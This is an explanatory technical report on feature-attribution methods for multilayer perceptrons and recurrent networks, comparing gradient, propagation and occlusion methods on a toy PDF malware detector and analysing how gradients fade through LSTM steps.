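# Explaining recurrent networks and multilayer perceptrons without access to their gradients

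## What is being explained, and what can be seen without access to the model?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of features, such as the measured properties of a PDF file, and returns a prediction, such as a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to that score. If a malware detector flagged a harmless invoice, an analyst would look at the features with the largest numbers to find out why.

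White-box attribution methods use a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations of its units, or its gradients. Black-box methods only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Each input, together with its output, is called a query. Researchers first developed many attribution methods on image classifiers. The 2018 paper that introduced LEMNA, a black-box method for security software, claimed that existing methods suited convolutional networks but worked poorly for the other common designs.

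### Three kinds of network

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) lists multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and recurrent networks as prevalent designs in security software.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function φ. For a whole layer, this is h = φ(Wx + b). A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Mimicus+, one of the detectors that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt, feeds 135 properties of a PDF file through two hidden layers of 200 units each, so it has 27,000 weights between the input and the first hidden layer alone. An MLP has no built-in notion of neighbouring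 features, so the network computes the same function if the 135 input columns are shuffled and the weights are shuffled to match.

The units in a convolutional neural network (CNN) have neighbours. Each layer slides a small filter over a grid or a sequence, so a unit at position t depends only on a window around t. For a sequence and a filter of length l, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, write this as h = φ(W ∗ x[t − l/2 : t + l/2] + b), with the same W at every position. One can therefore trace each unit back to the patch of pixels or bytes it depends on.

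A recurrent neural network (RNN) goes through a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector called the hidden state forward. In the simplest version, the Elman network, the state after step t is

h_t = φ(W_in·x_t + W_rec·h_{t−1} + b).

The weights are the same at every step. The last hidden state usually feeds the output layer, so anything the network retains of a sentence's first word has to survive every update in between.

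The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the best-known attempt to make it survive. Alongside the hidden state h it keeps a second vector, the cell state c, and it controls traffic into and out of c with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. In the notation of *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), one step goes like this:

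```
f_t = σ(W_f·[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i·[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i)        input gate
g_t = tanh(W_c·[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c)     candidate values
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t          cell state
o_t = σ(W_o·[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)        output gate
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                    hidden state
```

Here σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The subscripted f_t is a gate. Plain f always means a whole network.)

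An LSTM updates its cell state by multiplying the old value by the forget gate and adding a candidate value multiplied by the input gate. For example, if a cell holds the value 2, the forget gate is at 0.9, the input gate is at 0.5 and the candidate value is 0.8, the new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. With the output gate at 0.5, the hidden state passed to the next step is 0.5 × tanh(2.2), or about 0.49. In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) call this additive update the constant error carousel and describe it, together with the gates, as the cure for the vanishing gradients of earlier recurrent networks. How well it works depends on the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, a stored value keeps about 35 per cent of its size after ten steps.

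The original cell had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added one in 2000 so that the network could reset itself. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared a standard cell with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant did significantly better than the standard cell, and the forget gate and the output activation (the tanh in the last line above) were its most critical parts. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative that merges the input and forget gates into one and drops the separate cell state.

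### Where people use them in 2026

Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, replaced LSTMs in text generation after 2017. MLPs and recurrent networks are still in regular use, mostly on data other than text.

For MLPs that means tables, with one row per customer, file or patient and one column per property. The main alternatives are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and newer foundation models pretrained on large numbers of tables. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a tuned ensemble of MLPs ranks a few places above LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree library, at its default settings. Without ensembling, the tuned MLP ranks well below LightGBM. RealMLP is another way to improve on a plain MLP. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) uses it as a baseline on company data and describes it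 as an MLP with architectural changes and carefully chosen default settings for tables. *OmniTabBench* (2026) includes both a plain MLP and RealMLP among the four models it uses to grade dataset difficulty.

Recurrent networks are used for data that arrives in order, such as sensor readings or bank card transactions. Zhao and colleagues list healthcare, finance, energy and climate among the sources of such series. In 2024, Pöppel and colleagues cited flood-warning models and the magnetic control of nuclear fusion as applications that still used LSTMs.

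Recurrence has also returned in state-space models, which carry a hidden state from step to step but use an update that is linear in that state. Their appeal is that they need less computation and memory for long sequences. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), a Transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length and its memory grows linearly, whereas these models' computation grows linearly and their memory stays constant. *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026) describes a tracker that uses a Mamba-3 layer for that reason, since one track can span hundreds of video frames. Old information fades in state-space models much as it does under a forget gate. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), every coordinate of the state decays at its own rate in Mamba-1, all coordinates within a block decay together in Mamba-2, and Mamba-3 adds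 a rotation, so that the state changes direction as well as size.

A state-space model can also be both recurrent and convolutional. As *GHOST* (2026) explains, a state-space recurrence whose coefficients stay fixed over time is a linear RNN, and it can also be unrolled into a single long convolution. The two forms compute the same outputs from the same inputs. Anyone who claims that an explanation method works on convolutional networks but fails on recurrent networks therefore needs to specify which property of the network they mean.

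### Attribution, gradient, baseline, fidelity

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the definition of attribution that much of the later literature follows. Let F be the network, x = (x1, …, xn) the input and x′ a baseline input. An attribution is a vector (a1, …, an) in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. Positive numbers count towards the prediction and negative ones against it.

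The simplest candidate for such a vector is the gradient, the list of slopes ∂F/∂x_i. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients, which are the same everywhere, and practitioners have long multiplied coefficients by feature values to see what drove a prediction. In a neural network, the slopes can change considerably over a short distance, which causes most of the problems with gradients.

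A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to what would have happened without it, so the baseline provides a definite value to represent the feature's absence. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, and for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call the baseline the reference and say domain knowledge should guide the choice. They used zeros for handwritten digits, since the background of those pictures is zero. For DNA sequences, where no letter means "nothing", they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

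The choice of baseline can change the scores even when the model stays the same. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) formally defines a baseline method as a function of the input, the baseline and the network. Zero is the usual default, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that when a method multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a feature whose value is zero can never receive any credit. That does little harm when zero means that a file contains no script, but it is a problem when zero is a temperature in degrees, because that reading carries information.

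Fidelity measures how true an explanation is to the model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines it for the case in which a simple model imitates a complicated one, as the accuracy of the imitation scored against the black box's answers rather than the truth. Suppose a detector is right about 80 files out of 100 and a simple rule agrees with the detector on 95 of the 100. The rule's fidelity is 95 per cent, and some of that agreement is on files the detector gets wrong, because a faithful imitation should copy mistakes too. The survey also separates global explanations, which cover the whole logic of a model, from local ones, which cover a single decision. Attribution in the sense used here is local, so its fidelity concerns how the model behaves around one input.

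### Levels of access

How much of this anyone can compute depends on what the model's owner makes available. This access can be divided into five levels.

| What the user gets | What it allows | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Seeing whether a changed input flips the decision | Customer of a service that returns bare verdicts |
| Probabilities | Seeing how far a change moves the model's confidence | Customer of a service that returns confidence values |
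| Raw scores | The same, before the last function squashes the numbers | Developer; some outside evaluators by agreement |
| Gradients | Gradient-based attribution | Developer; an auditor with a special interface |
| Full weights | Every white-box method, and altering the network itself | Developer; anyone, if the weights are public |

With two classes, the network computes a raw score s and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). If removing a feature halves the score from 8 to 4, the probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, which is less than two percentage points, and a user who sees only probabilities may think the feature hardly matters. In principle, the user can recover s exactly by computing log(p/(1 − p)), but not if the service rounds to two decimals and returns 1.00 for the score of 8.

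Access to a model's gradients usually comes with access to its weights, but it doesn't have to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model, including computing gradients, but can't copy its parameters.

The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" have different meanings across these literatures. Warnecke and colleagues call a method black-box if it assumes no knowledge of the network and its parameters. Casper and colleagues count the probabilities a model samples from as grey-box information, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use grey-box access to mean access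 to logs, prompts and other records of a deployment. In this report, a black-box method works only from the outputs a service returns, whether those are labels, probabilities or raw scores.

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the model's owner typically has white-box access, a firm that deploys somebody else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator or outside incident team has black-box access. They add that access can be incomplete in practice. Someone may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the instructions the model was running under. Outside auditors mostly have the lower levels of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to the most advanced systems is often limited to queries and is at the developer's discretion, though a few bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute get deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability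 and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should get at least query access, which leaves open whether query access is enough.

Most of those papers were written with large general-purpose models in mind. Analysts often have more access to the smaller classifiers that concern us here. Warnecke and colleagues observe that a stand-alone malware detector usually computes its predictions and its explanations in the same place, so an analyst who can access the network there uses a black-box method by choice. A customer of a remote service does not have that choice, and neither does an auditor whom the owner allows only to send queries.

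### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to say what the correct attribution would be, so it helps to have a toy one whose every output fits in a table:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3

Each input is either 0 or 1. The first part of the function extends a one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to two inputs, following a diagram that Shrikumar and colleagues drew to show where attribution methods fail. The whole function is a small MLP. One hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), another passes x3 through unchanged, and the output layer multiplies them by −1 and 0.5 respectively, then adds the results and a bias of 1.

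For example, suppose the score measures how suspicious a PDF file looks. Let x1 indicate whether the file contains a script, x2 whether it runs something when opened, and x3 whether its fonts are odd.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The third input adds 0.5 regardless of the other two. On these inputs, the first two behave like a logical "or". Either one raises the score by 1 if the other is absent, but adding the second has no further effect because the ReLU has already reached zero.

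A user with the lowest level of access would see less than this. If the service reports "malicious" whenever the score is above 0.75, the label depends only on whether x1 or x2 is present, and no number of queries would reveal that the fonts affect the score. A user who receives the raw score can recover the whole table with eight queries, but only because the example is so small. With the 135 yes-or-no features of Mimicus+, the full table would have 2^135 rows, a 41-digit number, and a black-box method can query only a tiny sample of them.

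The prediction to explain is the last row, f(1, 1, 1) = 1.5. The baseline is the all-zeros file, which scores 0. The question is how much of the 1.5 is due to the script, how much to the action on opening and how much to the fonts.

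## Do gradient, occlusion and propagation methods work only on convolutional networks?

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) began their case against the image-oriented explanation methods of the day by observing that most security classifiers are recurrent networks, which handle long sequences of machine code well, or MLPs, which are efficient enough to run on large numbers of files. Lists of file properties lack the grid-like structure, found in pictures, that CNNs handle well.

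Saliency maps are heatmaps of gradient scores, and DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates activation differences. According to Guo and colleagues, both approaches need special operations on convolutional and pooling layers, which RNNs and MLPs don't have. A pooling layer shrinks a feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small region.

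They also complained that a gradient score can miss a feature that matters, because many units have flat stretches where the gradient is zero. They added that explanations good enough for a picture may not be good enough for code. If the highlighted pixels are slightly off at the edge of an orange, the viewer can still understand the explanation, but a wrongly highlighted byte can mislead an analyst about what a program does.

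The paper's own comparison of methods is milder than this suggests. It gives the white-box methods partial credit for supporting RNNs and MLPs, and a footnote mentions an earlier study that used saliency maps on an RNN but ignored the dependencies between features. So Guo and colleagues knew that saliency maps could be used on an RNN, but they didn't measure how well they worked. Their experiments compared LEMNA only with LIME, another black-box method, and with randomly picked features. (They also tried SHAP, a relative of LIME, and found it slower and less accurate.) Their case against gradients and propagation therefore rests on how those methods work, which readers can check against the formulas.

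### Gradients

Write S(x) for the score of the class to be explained. The plain gradient method gives feature i the score

r_i = |∂S/∂x_i|,

though some authors square the slope instead. Software computes the slopes by backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. If unit i feeds unit j in the next layer, the slope of j's output with respect to i's output is w_ij·φ′(z_j), where z_j is the weighted sum going into unit j. To get from an input to the final score, one multiplies these factors along each path through the network and then adds up the paths.

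That recipe doesn't require a convolution. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out that the sum over paths covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers alike, because a missing connection is a weight of zero. A convolutional layer, for example, is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. They exclude units that multiply two signals, such as the gates of an LSTM, which also need the product rule.

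CNNs need an extra step for max-pooling layers. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes how the backward pass through such a layer sends the gradient only to the position that held the maximum. An MLP has no pooling layers, so its backward pass is simpler. Warnecke and colleagues list convolution and pooling among the things that make CNNs hard to explain, because one has to "unfold" and "unpool" the output. The only other image-specific step that Ayyar and colleagues describe for this method comes at the end. Each pixel in a colour picture has three values, and its score is the largest of their three gradients in absolute value.

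Gradient scores were used on MLPs years before Simonyan and colleagues drew them as saliency maps for image networks in 2013. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trace the scores back to work on MLPs by Dimopoulos and colleagues in 1995 and Gevrey and colleagues in 2003.

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

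r_i = x_i·∂S/∂x_i.

The two scores measure different things. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, two investments of x1 and x2 grow to a total capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra pound would add more to the total in the second investment. The products of slope and amount invested show where the total came from. If somebody put £10,000 into the first investment and £100 into the second, the first contributed £10,500 and the second £1,000.

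Gradient × input can still give misleading scores in a network because slopes can jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the slope and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the slope is 1 and the output is 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the bias gets −10.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

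r_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In practice the integral is a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, so the user can check the total and add more points if it is off.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, and other researchers later found counterexamples to their claim that only this method satisfied them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* offers four replacement sets. One set combines completeness with linearity (if one network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores), a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output, and a symmetry condition. These conditions concern only the function that the network computes, so they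 apply to a CNN in the same way as to any other network.

### Propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. Under the widely used epsilon rule, unit i in one layer receives

R_i = Σ_j [a_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))]·R_j

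from the units j in the next layer, where a_i is the output of unit i, z_j is the weighted sum into unit j including its bias, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For example, if a unit without a bias has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its weighted sum, they receive 4 and 2.

Layer-wise relevance propagation comes from image recognition, but *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined it for multilayer networks in general. The paper introduced it with a network of seven units (three inputs, three hidden units and one output) that contains no convolution. It also applied the method to bag-of-words image classifiers, which aren't neural networks. Other researchers have since used it on data other than images. *Explaining the unique nature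 of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for instance, applies it to measurements of how people walk.

On a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient × input, apart from the effect of ε. Ancona and colleagues explain this by showing that passing relevance back through a unit amounts to multiplying by φ(z)/z, the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, both this ratio and the slope are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same equivalence through the terms of a Taylor expansion.

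The epsilon rule does restrict the network's activation function. A logistic unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio φ(z)/z is about 50, whereas the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to give meaningful scores on CNNs built from such units because a few features received nearly all the relevance.

Practitioners also tune LRP for images. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of networks that classify tissue samples, applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layer. For the convolutional layers, it uses a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately. An MLP has no convolutional layers, so someone explaining one can do without the second rule.

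DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it compares every unit's activation with the activation the same unit has on a baseline input. For a weighted sum, the contribution of each input is its weight times its change from the baseline. For a nonlinearity h = φ(z), the change in z is multiplied by

m = (h − h′)/(z − z′),

where the primes mark values at the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. They state the rule for weighted sums explicitly for dense layers, another name for fully connected ones, as well as for convolutional layers. So the claim that activation differences need convolution is wrong about the very method Guo and colleagues cite for it.

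DeepLIFT has a different weakness. It can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and so can LRP, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. For example, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are equal for all non-negative inputs, and both output 1 at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Black-box methods depend only on the function, so they couldn't tell the two networks apart.

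### Where feature maps matter

Zeiler and Fergus proposed deconvolution for CNNs, but its steps can also be applied to fully connected layers. As Ayyar and colleagues describe it, the method works backwards through the network. It first undoes each max-pooling layer by putting values back where the maxima were and zeros everywhere else. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters flipped horizontally and vertically, which is the same operation as passing a gradient back through the convolution. In a fully connected layer, the equivalent operation is multiplication by the transposed weight matrix, and there is no pooling to undo.

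What separates deconvolution from the plain gradient is its handling of ReLUs. Let z be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass and g the signal arriving on the way back:

```
plain gradient            pass g on if z > 0
deconvolution             pass g on if g > 0
guided backpropagation    pass g on if z > 0 and g > 0
```

Guided backpropagation, by Springenberg and colleagues, combines the other two rules and produces sharper pictures. All three run on an MLP with ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues describe deconvolution and guided backpropagation as specific to an activation function, and reserve "specific to an architecture" for Grad-CAM. An LSTM uses logistic and tanh units instead of ReLUs, and Warnecke and colleagues mark deconvolution and guided backpropagation as unsupported for recurrent networks. Guo and colleagues are therefore right about recurrent networks but wrong about MLPs with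 ReLUs. Both methods also discard negative signals, so they can fail to show evidence against a prediction, which would worry a malware analyst.

With class activation mapping (CAM), the objection holds in full. The method comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) and requires a network that averages each feature map of its last convolutional layer over all positions and feeds the averages to the output layer. Let f_k(i, j) be the value of the k-th map at position (i, j), N the number of positions and w_k the weight of that map for the class. In the notation of *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which applies CAM to the detection of developing epilepsy, the class score is

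S = Σ_k w_k·(1/N)·Σ_{i,j} f_k(i, j),

and exchanging the two sums gives a score for each position:

CAM(i, j) = Σ_k w_k·f_k(i, j).

Grad-CAM drops the requirement for averaging layers. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over the map's positions, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

Both formulas need the positions (i, j), and the hidden units of an MLP have none, so neither formula can produce a map. If we treated each of the 200 units in the last hidden layer of Mimicus+ as a map with a single position, CAM would return one number, the class score without its bias, and the user would learn nothing about the 135 features. The input doesn't have to be an image, though. A CNN that slides filters along the bytecode of an Android app also has feature maps with positions, so Grad-CAM can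 highlight a stretch of code.

### Occlusion needs only queries

Occlusion removes a feature and measures how far the score falls. With a baseline of zero, the score of feature i is

r_i = S(x) − S(x with x_i set to 0).

Guo and colleagues list occlusion among the white-box methods. They concede that a few such methods can run in a black-box setting, but say they would perform worse without access to the intermediate layers. That is a fair description of methods that switch off hidden units, but it doesn't apply to the formula above, which uses only two outputs of the model. Ayyar and colleagues correctly classify the version of occlusion that slides a grey square over a picture as a black-box method.

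A customer of a remote malware detector could run occlusion on a PDF file with 135 features by sending 136 queries, one for the original and one for each feature removed. The detector could be an MLP, an RNN or something other than a neural network. Arras and colleagues describe a version for text, which sets every number in a word's vector to zero, and cite earlier work that used it on recurrent networks.

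Occlusion needs a forward pass for each feature or group of features, whereas backpropagation scores all features in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues mention one refinement of occlusion that could take hours for a single image. This is a reason to prefer gradients when they are available, for CNNs as much as for other networks.

### Saturation on the example network

The toy PDF detector from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, is an MLP. Most of these methods run on it, but that doesn't guarantee good answers. At the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, they give the following scores.

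| Method | What the network must have | Script (x1) | Action on opening (x2) | Odd fonts (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slopes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | Slopes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Layers of weighted sums, suitable activation function | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Layers of weighted sums, no multiplying units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
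| Deconvolution | ReLUs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLUs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Feature maps with positions | – | – | – |
| Single-feature occlusion | Nothing beyond an output to query | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Six of the eight methods that run attribute the full 1.5 to the fonts, although a file with odd fonts and nothing else scores only 0.5.

The cause is saturation. The hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and at this input the number inside the brackets is −1. A small change to x1 or x2 leaves it negative, so the unit stays at zero and the slope is zero. Removing either feature raises the number only to 0, where the unit still outputs zero, so single-feature occlusion also misses the effect of x1 and x2. In four queries, f(1, 1, 1), f(0, 1, 1) and f(1, 0, 1) all return 1.5, and only f(1, 1, 0) is lower, at 1. The epsilon rule gives the unit no relevance because its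 output is zero. The fonts get 0.5, and the output layer's bias absorbs the remaining 1.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it also uses slopes from before the unit went flat. On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), every feature has the value α. The number inside the ReLU is 1 − 2α, which is positive until α = 0.5. The slopes for x1 and x2 are therefore 1 in the first half of the line and 0 in the second, so each averages 0.5. The slope for x3 is 0.5 throughout. The scores sum to 1.5, as completeness requires.

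DeepLIFT computes the scores in one step. Between the baseline and the input, the number inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The first two features each have a weight of −1 into the unit, and the unit's output also has a weight of −1, so each feature scores 0.5.

This seems to be the only fair answer. The fonts always add 0.5, and the first two features are interchangeable, so they should share the remaining 1 equally. The fair answer is less clear for other functions. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, while the method behind SHAP, which averages over the possible orders of adding the features, gives each feature a half. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

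Guo and colleagues were thus right that zero gradients hide features, but saturation also occurs in CNNs, because it comes from the shape of the activation function and from features that can stand in for each other. Sundararajan and colleagues show this on an object-recognition network, where plain gradients highlight irrelevant parts of a picture of a fireboat. Explaining probabilities adds more saturation, since they barely change when the raw score is high. This shrinks every feature's gradient score by the same factor, which preserves the ranking, but it can distort the proportions between features' occlusion scores.

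They also objected that newer methods, including DeepLIFT, handle zero gradients by approximation and so lose fidelity. This is partly right about DeepLIFT, which Ancona and colleagues describe as a quick approximation of integrated gradients that is usually good, especially on simple models, but fails on recurrent networks with gates. Integrated gradients approximates only the integral, and using more points on the line can make that error arbitrarily small.

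A better objection to integrated gradients does not depend on architecture. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods generally cannot capture conflicts between features. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), where x1 means that a file contains a script and x2 means that a trusted publisher signed it. When both are present, the number inside the ReLU is negative along the entire line from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero. But the signature has a large effect, since the unit would output 1 without it. Single-feature occlusion correctly gives the signature a score of −1, after three queries. An analyst who uses integrated gradients to fix the failures of occlusion can therefore miss an effect that occlusion would have found.

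### What pictures make easier

The first advantage of images is that related features are easier to hide together. Occlusion failed on the toy detector because it removed one feature at a time. Removing the script and the action on opening together lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5 and reveals their joint contribution. In a picture, the features that can substitute for each other are often neighbouring pixels, so a grey square removes many of them at once. On a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, squares of 10 by 10 also cut the number of regions to test from 10,000 to 100. The 135 properties of a PDF file have no spatial order, so an analyst who suspects that two of them overlap has 9,045 pairs to choose from, and even more combinations if the overlap involves three.

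Patches don't solve the problem completely, because somebody still has to choose their size. Ancona and colleagues occluded the same image with squares of different sizes and got different heatmaps, and only those from the larger squares focused on the main subject.

Intermediate values also make sense for pictures, since a point halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph. But a point halfway between an empty file and the toy PDF is a file with half a script, which doesn't exist, so the network hasn't been trained to score it. Integrated gradients depends on such points. SmoothGrad, a popular way to clean up heatmaps, has a similar problem because it averages the scores over copies of the input with a little random noise added, which makes much less sense for a yes-or-no property than for brightness. Both methods still run on an MLP, but their scores partly reflect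 how the network happens to behave on inputs that no real file could produce.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the picture has pixels, but people still find them useful. As Guo and colleagues said, a person looking at a blurred highlight on an orange fills in the rest. With machine code, the same amount of blur could cover several instructions, and the analyst can't guess which one mattered.

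These advantages come more from the data than from the network. Bytes in a sequence also have neighbours, so an analyst can hide a window of them whether the classifier is a CNN or an RNN. Features in a table usually have no neighbours, and using a CNN wouldn't change that.

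## Why are recurrent networks harder to explain, and what works on them?

A recurrent network that reads 50 words applies the same layer 50 times. A method that works backwards from the output has to pass through all 50 applications to reach the first word. In an LSTM, it also has to pass through gates, which multiply one signal by another. The propagation rules for weighted sums don't specify how to share credit between the two factors of a product. These are better reasons for caution than the lack of convolutional layers, which Guo and colleagues complained about.

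### How the gradient of an early input fades

Suppose the class score S depends on the last hidden state, h_T. In an Elman network, the input x_t can affect S only through the hidden states from step t onwards, so the chain rule gives

∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} · … · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t.

Each step between t and T multiplies the gradient by the recurrent weight matrix W_rec, with its rows scaled by the slopes of the activation function. With a single hidden unit, this factor is a single number. A factor of 0.8 at every step leaves only about 0.00001 of the gradient after 50 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes the gradient 117 times larger.

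An LSTM has a second route, through the cell state, along which each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate alone:

∂S/∂x_t ≈ ∂S/∂h_T · o_T·(1 − tanh²(c_T)) · f_T·f_{T−1}·…·f_{t+1} · ∂c_t/∂x_t.

The formula omits the weaker influence that x_t has through later gates and candidate values. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about 0.005 of the gradient after 50 steps, while one that stays at 0.99 leaves about 0.6. Two LSTMs of the same design can therefore differ a hundredfold in the size of the gradient for an early input.

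In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this fading "vanishing saliency" and derive a much faster rate for it. Their formula multiplies the gradient by o_k·(1 − tanh²(c_k))·f_k at each step k, so over 50 steps the output gate enters 50 times instead of once. With an output gate at 0.5, a forget gate at 0.99 and a cell state near zero, their formula leaves less than a trillionth of the gradient after 50 steps, while the route through the cell state leaves 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.3 of it.

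The error comes from writing the chain rule for the hidden state alone. The cell state goes to the next step without passing through the output gate, so that gate and the tanh matter only where the network finally reads the cell out. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) find the same product of forget gates, with no repeated output gate, when they pass relevance back through the cell. They assume for simplicity that the candidate values depend only on the current input. Ismail and colleagues are right that the forget gate controls the fading, but their formula greatly exaggerates how fast it happens.

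A faded gradient can also be correct. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, the cell retains only half a per cent of what it took in 50 steps earlier. Removing that input would hardly change the output, so a score near zero is accurate.

The trouble starts when the network keeps the information and the gradient fades anyway. Take a recurrent unit that computes

h_t = tanh(3·h_{t−1} + x_t)

and starts at zero. If the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0, the state climbs to about 0.995 and stays there, so the output after 50 steps still depends entirely on the first input. But the slope of each step at that level is only 3 × (1 − 0.995²), or about 0.03, and every further step multiplies the gradient by 0.03 again. This is the saturation of the toy PDF detector, repeated at every step.

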